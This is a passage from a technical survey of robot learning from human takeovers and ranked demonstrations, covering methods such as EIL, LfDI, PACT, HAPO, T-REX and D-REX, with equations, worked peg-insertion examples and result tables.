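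HG-DAgger learns from this how to get off the rim. RLIF penalizes step 49, where the robot pressed down once more without making the jam worse. The critic has to pass the penalty back through nine transitions before it penalizes the action that caused the jam. This may partly explain why RLIF did so badly in Pronovost and colleagues' runs with stops only eight steps late.

### Expert Intervention Learning: a fixed window of blame

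Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, spread the blame over several steps. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), works as follows:

1. The robot runs until the human takes over.
2. The algorithm marks a fixed number of the robot's last steps as bad. It marks all earlier steps as good enough, since the human let them pass.
3. It stores the human's actions as corrections.
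4. It trains a cost function $Q(s,a)$ on all three kinds of data. Bad steps should cost more than a threshold $B$ and good steps no more than $B$. The human's action should cost less than any other action in the same state.
5. The robot picks the action with the lowest cost, and the cycle repeats with all the data so far.

The losses penalise each violation in proportion to its size:

$$\ell_{\text{good}}=\max(0,\,Q-B),\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=\max(0,\,B-Q),\qquad \ell_{\text{human}}=\sum_{a'}\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big).$$

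These formulas have no margin, so a cost of exactly $B$ for every action satisfies all of them. A reimplementation of EIL should probably require the costs of good and bad steps to differ from $B$ by some minimum amount.

Unlike a critic, this $Q$ does not pass value from one step to the next, so the bad labels have to reach back to the mistake. Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that plans 15 steps (about 3 metres) ahead, so they labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They say the planning distance mattered more than the driver's reaction time, which was usually much shorter.

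The algorithm can also mark the first few steps *after* a takeover as bad, since the human may take over in a state the robot should avoid. Spencer and colleagues left this option off for their skilled driver. The option would suit operators who hesitate at the start of a takeover, as *ROVE* describes.

On the real car, HG-DAgger learned to take a right-hand corner without collisions in 560 steps of driving, 223 of them by the human, while EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them by the human. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's dataset, which consisted largely of jerky recoveries, whereas EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the human did not intervene.

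The simulation experiments varied how much error the supervisor tolerated. A supervisor who stepped in at the slightest error slowed learning, because the robot never visited enough different states. One who rarely stepped in gave the robot too little to learn from. The longer journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), adds a supervisor who often judged similar-looking states very differently. With this supervisor, EIL learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, because some bad states were labeled good and vice versa.

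### Why a longer window is not enough

Late takeovers produce wrong labels even when the supervisor's judgement is consistent. EIL assumes the human takes over as soon as the robot leaves the good region. The table shows which steps different windows would mark as bad in the simplified peg attempt.

| Window | Steps marked bad | Correct steps marked bad | Label of the mistake at step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
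| 5 | 45–49 | 0 | good |
| 10 | 40–49 | 0 | bad |
| 15 | 35–49 | 5 | bad |
| 30 | 20–49 | 20 | bad |

The short window labels the mistake as good, while the longest labels it as bad along with two seconds of correct approach. More data can partly offset those wrong labels, because the robot makes the same approach in successful attempts, where those steps are labeled good. Early in training, however, the policy is poor and operators take over in most attempts, so few attempts are left to balance the labels.

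Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they used EIL as a baseline with late human takeovers. They tried bad windows of 5 and 30 steps before a takeover. Labeling all 30 steps as bad gave poor results, and so did labeling every step outside the bad window as good. As a compromise, they labeled as good only the steps more than 30 steps before a takeover.

### Learning from Delayed Interventions

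Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the operator how late she was. People are poor at estimating exact delays, so she chooses one of four coarse labels:

| Label | State of the robot when she took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | It had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly |
| 2 | It would have crashed within 10 steps, had slowed down a lot, or had missed a clear opportunity to finish |
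| 3 | It was about to fail unless someone intervened immediately |
| 4 | It had already crashed, or she could no longer prevent the failure |

The operator can add the labels after all the driving is over. The labels measure how bad the situation had become rather than how many seconds had passed, which fits the model behind the method. In that model, the operator has a private cost for each of the robot's actions and takes over when the total cost over the last 30 steps exceeds her threshold $\alpha$. A distracted operator has a higher threshold than an attentive one.

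Suppose segment $i$ ended in a takeover with threshold $\alpha_i$, and segment $j$ passed without one under threshold $\alpha_j$. Then the total costs satisfy

$$C_i>\alpha_i\quad\text{and}\quad C_j\le\alpha_j,\qquad\text{so}\quad C_i>C_j\ \text{ whenever }\ \alpha_i\ge\alpha_j .$$

If she took over at threshold 1 in one attempt and let another pass at threshold 3, the comparison is invalid, because she may have overlooked something worse in the second. The labels therefore determine which pairs of segments the learner can compare. Training proceeds in four stages:

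1. The operator supervises a weak starting policy, with a low target threshold. The policy retrains on her corrections after every attempt. As it improves, the target rises, to imitate a person who is coming to trust the robot.
2. The robot also makes some attempts without supervision. Any that end in failure automatically get label 4.
3. A network learns a cost $c(s,a)$ whose total over a segment ranks the valid pairs correctly.
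4. A new policy trains from scratch on the corrections and the learned cost.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in learning from preferences:

$$P(i\text{ costs more than }j)=\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}},\qquad C_i=\sum_{t\in i}c(s_t,a_t).$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If $C_i$ is larger by 2, it is 0.88.

Comparing whole segments lets the network learn which steps were to blame. For example, steps 20 to 49 of the simplified peg attempt can be compared with the same steps of an attempt that succeeded without help. The 20 approach steps are the same in both, so their costs cancel, and training can satisfy the comparison only by adjusting the costs from step 40 on. It can't separate the landing on the rim from the nine presses that followed, because they always occur together. This does little harm, since the robot has no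 reason to repeat either.

Many different costs would rank the segments correctly, so a further loss fixes the scale. It takes a state in which the expert acted, adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to her action $a^*$, and requires the cost to equal the size of the noise:

$$\mathcal L_c=\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\big(c(s,a^*+\varepsilon)-\|\varepsilon\|\big)^2+\lambda_c\|\theta_c\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the loss for ranking pairs wrongly, $\beta$ is its weight, and the last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta_c$ small. The policy's loss then combines the cost of its own action with imitation of the expert:

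$$\mathcal L_\pi=c\big(s,\pi(s)\big)^2+\|\pi(s)-a^*\|^2+\lambda_\pi\|\theta_\pi\|^2 .$$

The cost term applies in every recorded state, including those before the takeover, while the imitation term applies only where the expert acted. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the mistake at step 40 even though nobody demonstrated the right action there. In the formula, $\lambda_\pi$ only keeps the parameters $\theta_\pi$ small, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as balancing caution against progress. Adjusting that balance requires adding a weight to the cost term.

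### Results with late human drivers

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI on three simulated driving tasks, with human supervisors who controlled acceleration and steering. On Highway, the car must travel as far as possible in 500 steps. The other two tasks are getting through a roundabout and turning left across traffic. An attempt ends early if the car collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side. The preference baseline used at least as many human comparisons between pairs of segments as LfDI used takeovers.

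| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 0.85 | 0.612 | 0.362 | 0.520 | 0.449 |
| EIL | 130 | 1.00 | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.481 | 0.438 |
| Preference baseline | 513 | 0.83 | 0.654 | 0.319 | 0.505 | 0.455 |
| LfDI | 928 | 0.34 | 0.722 | 0.236 | 0.513 | 0.399 |

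LfDI leads by a very wide margin on Highway, where it also had the most data, more than 2,200 takeovers. EIL drove fastest there but failed every attempt. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its cost function, which rated too many dangerous steps as acceptable. EIL did much better on the roundabout, where it ended fewer attempts early than HG-DAgger, so wrong labels do not always ruin a fixed-window method.

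At the intersection, LfDI completed no more turns than HG-DAgger. Other cars in the simulator sometimes crash into each other and block the road, which limits how often any policy can finish. LfDI's failure rate there was 0.05 lower, only slightly more than one standard deviation.

On Highway, 99% of attempts ended early when the method was trained without the noisy-action loss, and 50% did when it was trained without the unsupervised attempts. The 50% figure is the fairer comparison with HG-DAgger's 85%, because HG-DAgger can't learn from attempts that contain no human actions. Averaging five cost networks lowered the rate of early endings from 34% to 28%.

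Much of the gain also depends on someone describing each delay accurately. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the driver's own labels with the target thresholds she had been asked to follow, the rate rose from 34% to 58% and the distance fell from 928 to 706, though this was still better than any of the other methods.

On the humanoid with the high-delay dataset, LfDI reached a reward of 3863 from 150 takeovers, compared with 3344 for HG-DAgger and 2433 for EIL. LfDI recovered about three fifths of the reward that HG-DAgger lost to the delay. HG-DAgger with prompt takeovers still scored higher, at 4165, so it is better for operators to first learn to react sooner, if they can.

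### What LfDI asks of the operator

Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a physical robot. A car with two controls is much easier to operate than a robot arm, and in the humanoid experiments, a program supplied both the corrections and the exact thresholds.

LfDI assumes that the expert's actions are optimal. If the operator pushes the peg past the hole, the noisy-action loss is zero for that push. Lowering the peg, which would have finished the task, gets a loss of 0.5 if it differs from her push by 0.5. The imitation term also trains the policy to push. If an operator is both late and clumsy, her corrections therefore need some other treatment, such as filtering before training.

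Labelling 2,200 takeovers at five seconds each would also take about three hours. Zhu and colleagues wrote their scale for driving, and "will crash within 10 steps" means little for a jammed peg, so anyone training a robot arm has to write a new scale. Several operators would need to agree on how to use it, because the method compares segments across attempts and one person may give a 2 where another gives a 3. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the delay automatically in future.

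### Letting a program decide when to take over

Three systems from 2026 use a program for most takeovers. All three keep a HIL-SERL-style off-policy learner, in which a critic evaluates the program's corrections, so the policy doesn't simply copy them.

UniIntervene, by Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, watches for stalled progress. A value network, trained beforehand on successful and failed attempts, estimates how far the task has advanced on a scale from 0 to 1. The trigger responds to

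$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the progress expected per step and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. When $R_t$ is high enough, the system searches a memory of past takeovers for the most similar failure, retrieves a promising state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers toward it with a separate recovery policy.

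AutoSERL, the system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), instead compares the position of the robot's hand with a single recorded demonstration. If the hand strays more than 2 cm from the part of the demonstrated path it should have reached, the program moves it back. If the nearest point on the path has moved less than 5 mm in 20 steps while the robot is close to the target object, the program backs the hand off and replays that part of the demonstration. With fixed starting positions, the program permanently stops intervening after the first successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

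A program reacts more consistently than a person, but not necessarily faster. In the simplified peg attempt, the 4 mm error is too small to trigger AutoSERL's distance rule, and the stagnation rule would fire at about step 60, ten steps after the operator takes over. UniIntervene also waits for a stall to persist. Its factor $1-V_t$ makes it less sensitive near the end of a task, so it would be slow to react to a jammed peg that the value network scores as almost inserted. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated value network can trigger a recovery too early or too late.

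UniIntervene averaged 88% success over five real tasks, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The gain in success could be due to chance, since each method had 100 test attempts.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks. It reached that success rate sooner than HIL-SERL on the three hanging tasks (35 minutes instead of 70 for hanging a spoon), in the same time on two others, and two minutes later on USB insertion. However, each task in this comparison had a fixed starting position, which favours a method that follows one recorded path.

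*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared all these systems on five single-arm tasks. Its own system, a successor to UniIntervene, learns during training whether to leave the policy in control, steer the robot back to a demonstrated path, or run a task-specific program built from simple movements. It also withholds help for short periods to test what the policy can do alone.

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
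|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

With 300 test attempts per method, the six-point lead is probably real ($p\approx0.04$), though the p-value doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. AutoSERL scored low partly because it was tested on tasks it wasn't designed for. When the gripper closed without catching a ring, for instance, AutoSERL returned to the demonstrated path but never reopened the gripper.

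The human-effort figures depend heavily on the operator. On the three tasks that appear in both UniIntervene papers, people controlled an average of about 37% of HIL-SERL's steps in the earlier paper and 60% in the later one. These figures also leave out other kinds of help. With UniIntervene++, 56% of training steps ran under some form of assistance, nearly all of it automatic. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, so someone has to provide such a program for each new task. Lin and colleagues also kept a person on hand for emergencies, and Liu, Yu and colleagues labelled AutoSERL's rewards by hand.

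## Learning from ranked suboptimal behaviour

Zhu and colleagues' method compared segments of driving to identify which steps were at fault. Comparisons can also let a robot outperform its teachers. If a person can tell which of two clumsy attempts is better, a learning algorithm can infer a reward from what the better one has more of, then train the robot to collect more of that reward than either attempt did.

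Learning from ranked behaviour is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour. The usual version finds a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a robot that maximises it performs about as well as the demonstrator. With a ranking, the reward only has to be higher for better attempts, so the robot can outperform the demonstrator.

### The pairwise ranking loss

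A network gives each state a reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$, and an attempt $\tau$ scores the sum $\hat R(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s)$. If $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}} .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with rewards in place of costs.

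The table shows one gradient update computed from two 20-step recordings of the peg task. In both, the robot carries the peg for the first 12 steps. For the last eight, the peg sits on the rim in recording A and is over or in the hole in recording B, which ranks higher. Each kind of state is given a single adjustable reward, and the step size is 0.05.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for carrying | 0 | 0 |
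| Reward on the rim | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| Reward at the hole | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Total for A | 0.80 | −1.12 |
| Total for B | 0.40 | 2.32 |
| Probability that B is better | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Loss | 0.91 | 0.03 |

The carrying steps occur equally often in both recordings, so their effects cancel. A robot that reached the hole after eight steps would now collect a total reward of $12\times0.29\approx3.5$, more than B did. Neither recording shows an approach this quick, but reinforcement learning on this reward would favour it.

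### T-REX: rankings from people

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) called this method T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It trains the reward on short snippets, each given the rank of the attempt it came from, and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning. It needs no record of the demonstrator's actions.

The demonstrations for T-REX came from an agent saved at intervals during training, so their quality varied. With correct rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of eight Atari games. When it learned from the worst demonstrations for a simulated cheetah, the cheetah ran 47 units, compared with 13 in the best of those demonstrations. On a four-legged robot with better demonstrations, T-REX did much worse than the best one, covering 7 units compared with 55.

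To test how T-REX handles ranking errors, Brown and colleagues repeatedly swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranked list for a one-legged hopper. T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. These swaps mostly misorder demonstrations of similar quality, which probably does less harm than ranking a bad demonstration as a good one.

They also had crowd workers watch pairs of game videos and pick the better player, with six votes per pair. According to the text, the resulting rankings were 63 to 88% accurate, but the detailed results list Enduro at 58.6%. Guessing would give 50%. The scores below are for the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat optimistic.

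| Game | Accuracy of crowd rankings | Best demonstration | T-REX, true rankings | T-REX, crowd rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
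| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on five of eight games. Ranking accuracy does not predict the outcome well. T-REX succeeded on Beam Rider with 37% of the pairs ranked wrongly, but failed on Hero even with perfect rankings.

The way snippets are chosen is a weak point on a robot arm. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues made sure that the snippet from the better attempt never started earlier than the one from the worse attempt, which encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on. Like Zhang and colleagues' progress filter, such a reward could penalise lifting a jammed peg.

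T-REX can also work without a human ranking by assuming that an agent's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. This worked about as well as true rankings on most of the simulated locomotion tests. But Sala Sisó and colleagues' humanoid got worse in its second round of training, so ordering its attempts by date would have ranked the worse ones highest.

### D-REX and SSRR: rankings from added noise

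Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the human ranking altogether. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Run it at several noise levels. At level $\epsilon$, each action is random with probability $\epsilon$.
3. Rank every attempt with less noise above every attempt with more.
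4. Train a reward on these rankings with T-REX, then a policy on the reward.

D-REX assumes that the cloned policy is clearly better than random behaviour and that adding more noise makes it worse. It beat the best demonstration on eight of nine simulated tasks, the exception being Pong.

The paper also gives a condition under which a learned policy must beat its demonstrator. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ in any state, it is enough that

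$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ and $J(\mathcal D)$ are the true returns of the best policy and the demonstrations, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one, provided that the reward is equally accurate.

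Rankings help make the learned reward more accurate. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out all the weightings that would reverse it. Seven random comparisons would eliminate about 99% of the possibilities, although Brown, Goo and Niekum say that truly random ones are not available in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also treats human comparisons as linear constraints that make the reward less ambiguous.

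Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a flaw in how D-REX uses noise. Its ranking loss depends only on the order of the noise levels. For three attempts with increasing noise, the loss is smallest when the middle attempt's total reward is exactly halfway between the other two, so noise levels of 0, 1 and 100% produce the same three totals as 0, 50 and 100%.

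Their method, SSRR, measures how performance falls with noise. It first learns a rough reward and policy from the demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which the reward learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour while the policy tries to match them. It runs the policy at many noise levels $\eta$, scores the attempts with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

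$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0 .$$

SSRR then trains a new reward function to give each attempt the total that the curve predicts. Across ten simulated environments, such curves explained 99.6% of the variance in true performance, compared with 81% for the shape implied by D-REX. On three locomotion tasks, policies trained with SSRR scored 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the demonstrations, while those trained with D-REX scored 1.4 to 1.9 times as much. For both methods, Chen and colleagues kept whichever of five learned rewards agreed best with the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

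They also taught a real seven-joint robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. The SSRR policy succeeded in 75% of its strokes and the AIRL policy in 20%. SSRR's successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations. They could not send uniformly random speeds to the joints, so they added Gaussian noise at nine levels. Performance fell clearly from the lowest noise level to the highest.

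Ranking attempts by how much noise was added suits a free swing, which gets gradually worse as noise increases. A peg with 1.5 mm of clearance may jam at every noise level above the lowest, which would make most of the ranked attempts equally bad. A little random motion could also shake a jammed peg into its hole, which would reverse the ranking. SSRR would detect this only if its rough reward scored the success highly, and even then its S-shaped curve could not represent performance that rises and then falls with noise.

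### Comparisons that come free with takeovers

Every takeover provides two comparisons with no extra work from the operator. She chose her own action over the one the robot was about to take, and she intervened after the pre-takeover segment but let other stretches of robot behaviour continue.

In the peg attempt, the first comparison is true when the operator lifts the peg off the rim and false when she pushes it past the hole. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that only 52 to 70% of corrections beat the action they replaced, which is close to the range for the less accurate crowd rankings. But T-REX's tolerance for errors doesn't carry over directly to corrections, because wrong votes on different pairs can cancel out, while an operator's habitual mistakes do not.

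The comparison also misleads when the operator and the robot merely follow different strategies, because it teaches the robot that its own is worse.

Comparing segments is safer because both really happened, and the operator only has to judge them. Needless takeovers and careless matching still produce false pairs. For example, if the undisturbed segments mostly show the arm crossing the table and the pre-takeover segments mostly show the peg near the hole, a network can satisfy every comparison by learning that being near the hole is bad. The two segments in a pair should therefore come from the same stage of the task.

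### PACT: correcting the critic with the operator's choice

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, add both kinds of information to HIL-SERL. Their concern is that a rescued attempt ends in success, so the critic passes credit for the success back to the robot's mistakes. Their method, PACT, adds these steps:

1. Before training, a small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far the task has advanced, from 0 to 1.
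2. After each attempt with a takeover, the method looks for a point before it where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect segment runs from there until progress has recovered, or until the takeover.
3. At the first step of the takeover, it stores the human's action $a^h$ and a fresh sample $a^\pi$ of what the policy would have done.
4. It measures how far the critic disagrees with the operator, $A=\max\big(Q(s,a^\pi)-Q(s,a^h),\,0\big)$, and subtracts a share of $A$ from the critic's target at each suspect step. The share rises from 5% at the start of the segment to 100% at its end.
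5. The policy gets an extra loss, with a weight of 0.2, that pulls its average action $\bar a$ toward the human's and away from its own:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=\|\bar a-a^h\|^2+\frac{1}{\|\bar a-a^\pi\|^2+\epsilon}.$$

Suppose the critic wrongly values pressing at 0.77 and the operator's lift at 0.70, and the suspect segment covers steps 30 to 49. The targets then fall by 0.07 at step 49, 0.017 at step 40 and 0.003 at step 30. If the critic already values the lift more highly than pressing, the targets stay the same.

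The correction therefore applies only when the critic scores the robot's action above the operator's, and it always favours the operator's choice. That is reasonable early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. Later, a well-trained critic may be right to score the robot's action higher, and the larger the gap between the scores, the larger the penalty on the steps that led to that point. The progress check limits the damage because the penalty applies only to steps that also look like a setback.

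The policy loss has a similar bias. If the human's action is 0.3 from the robot's and $\epsilon$ is tiny, the loss is smallest about 1.1 from the robot's action, far past the human's. The critic's term in the full objective limits how far the policy moves, but a clumsy correction still pushes it further than plain imitation would.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a six-jointed arm:

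| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success | HIL-SERL steps under human control | PACT steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Insert a block in a slot | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Pick out a banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Put an eggplant on a plate | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
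| Average | 58% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes, with gains on every task, although the results have no error bars. On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% for the full method, 80% without the policy loss and 60% without the critic's correction, so the correction contributed more.

PACT may also overcorrect. On the suspect segments, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return that followed by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15 and had the larger error on four of the five tasks. But that return includes the human's rescue, so the robot would probably have earned less on its own, and some underestimation is appropriate.

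The progress check may miss a jam, because a jam stalls progress rather than lowering it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that non-monotonic or repetitive motion can mislead the progress model. They did not vary the operators' skill.

### HAPO: preferences for large models without a critic

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, train a VLA directly on comparisons between good and bad actions, without a reward or a critic. Similar methods for language models usually need a good and a bad answer to the same question. Robots rarely have such pairs because they cannot return to the same state to try the other action. The paper's method, HAPO, therefore uses an existing loss that needs only a good or bad label for each action.

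HAPO labels the robot's last ten steps before a takeover as undesirable and everything else as desirable, including all human actions. With $\rho=\log\big(\pi(a|o)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|o)\big)$, which measures how much likelier an action has become since the last round of training, the model maximises

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\rho-z_0)&\text{for desirable actions}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-\rho)&\text{for undesirable actions,}\end{cases}$$

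where $\sigma$ here is the logistic function and $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the previous model. The weight $\lambda_D$ is larger when the model's action is far from the desirable one, and $\lambda_U$ is larger when it is close to the undesirable one.

HAPO gives the most weight to the human actions furthest from the policy's, whether good or bad, which is the opposite of the loss filter in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Its ten-step window would also miss the drift in the peg attempt.

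On four simulated tasks, HAPO raised the average success rate of a fine-tuned VLA from 40.5% to 48%. HG-DAgger-style cloning of the demonstrations and takeover data reached 39%, Sirius 39.5%, and HAPO's preference loss without its special weights 43.5%. If each policy was tested 50 times per task, as the even per-task percentages suggest, HAPO's gain over the starting policy could be due to chance ($p\approx0.13$).

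The real-world test, fitting a square onto a stick, is more convincing. Xia and colleagues collected 20 supervised attempts, then tested each policy 20 times under normal conditions and 20 times under each of three changes, to the stick's position, the background and the stick's colour. HAPO succeeded in 45 of the 80 attempts and the starting policy in 25 ($p\approx0.002$). Another preference method succeeded in 36, too small a difference from HAPO to show which is better. All these models produce actions as discrete tokens, and Xia and colleagues leave other kinds of VLA to future work.

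### A general reward from a million recordings

Much of the effort in T-REX goes into learning a new reward for each task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. Given an instruction and a video, the model predicts progress at each frame. It can also compare two videos and predict which shows the task done better.

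The comparisons come from the data without new human labels. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a normal video above a copy that runs partly backward. The reversed videos teach the model to notice a dropped object, but they could also teach it to give a necessary retreat a lower score.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on unseen scenes using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when a reward ranks every pair of attempts correctly and about 0 when its ranking is random. Progress prediction alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, which corresponds to ranking roughly four pairs in five correctly.

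The model then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning on a real arm, starting from a pretrained VLA. Success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward, another reward model. With 20 test attempts each, this difference could be due to chance ($p\approx0.08$). On a two-stage task, success was 70% with the model and 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, so the robot learned to do that.

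### Variety, practice time and loopholes

All of these methods need attempts of clearly different quality, which real datasets often lack. When *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tried to pair successes with failures in SOAR, a collection of autonomous robot attempts, many tasks had too few recordings or far more failures than successes. Practice under human supervision is a better source because it mixes failures, rescues and clean runs, but failures become rare as the policy improves, so keeping the early attempts preserves the contrast.

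Using a learned reward also requires a round of reinforcement learning. D-REX's locomotion policies trained for a million steps, which would take a robot arm 28 hours at ten steps a second, not counting resets. PACT avoids a separate round by adding comparisons to a learner that is already learning by trial and error, and HAPO needs no reinforcement learning at all. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) weights behaviour cloning with a value model trained on retries, so that local mistakes in mixed-quality demonstrations have less influence.

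A reward learned from rankings can extrapolate beyond the demonstrations, so a robot can outperform its teacher, but it can also exploit errors in the reward. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games that nobody won. In Q*bert, D-REX's policy used a known loophole to collect almost unlimited points, which counted as a success because the game's own score also rewards the loophole.

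The reward in the peg example also has a loophole. It gives 0.29 for every step over or in the hole, so a robot that hovers over the hole gets as much reward as one that seats the peg. Before the robot practises, a trainer can look for such loopholes by recording a few deliberate cheats, such as hovering or pressing on the rim, and checking that the learned reward ranks them below a real success. If it doesn't, the trainer can add those recordings to the ranking as the worst attempts.

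## Testing a method with simulated correctors

Testing how a method performs with a poor corrector takes complete training runs, whereas a few recorded cheats are enough to test a learned reward. People are hard to use for these runs because an operator can't repeat the same clumsy correction or intervene exactly one second late, and her habits change as the robot improves. Even the direct comparison of operators by Zhao and colleagues involved only two people.

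Testing with human correctors also takes a lot of time. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested Q-OIL and competing methods against four grades of corrector on three tasks, with three training runs for each combination. If each run lasted the 100,000 steps they use in simulation, a person working at ten steps a second would need 100 hours to supervise the runs for one method.

Most claims that a method tolerates bad corrections come from experiments in which a program supplies the corrections. Examples are RLIF's results with weak correctors, RIFT's results with late and missing stops, and MILE's lead over imitation methods in simulation. Researchers must choose when the program takes over, where its corrections come from and how long it keeps control, and each choice can change which method performs best.

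### Rules for when to take over

*Random gating* ignores what the robot is doing. In the RLIF paper, Luo and colleagues draw the step of the next takeover and its length $L$ from uniform distributions:

$$t_{\text{next}}\sim\mathcal U\{t+1,\dots,t+m\},\qquad L\sim\mathcal U\{L_{\min},\dots,L_{\max}\}.$$

The setting for a nominal 30% of steps under human control is $m=10$ with interventions of 1 to 5 steps. For 50% it is $m=5$ with 3 to 7 steps, and for 85% it is $m=2$ with 12 to 16 steps. Taking plain averages, I calculate that the robot would act for 5.5, 3 and 1.5 steps between takeovers, which puts the human's share nearer 35%, 63% and 90%. Measuring the share is safer than relying on the nominal figure. Random gating is a useful control because a method that learns as much from random takeovers as from timely ones isn't using their timing.

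*Gating by value gap* compares the robot's next action with the corrector's own, using a reference critic trained beforehand:

$$P(\text{takeover}\,|\,s)=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s))>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta,\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ is the corrector's policy, $\pi$ is the robot's, and $p$ is about 0.95. The corrector therefore takes over on 5% of steps where nothing is wrong. In a faultless attempt of 100 steps, the chance of at least one needless takeover is 99%.

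In practice, Luo and colleagues replace the fixed margin with a relative one, $0.97\,Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s))>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))$. Under a sparse reward and a discount of 0.99, this condition holds when the robot's action wastes at least four steps compared with the corrector's, however far away the goal is. This test gives wrong results when values are negative. With a reward of −1 per step, two equally good actions might both be worth −10. Since −9.7 is greater than −10, the corrector would take over even though the robot's action was just as good.

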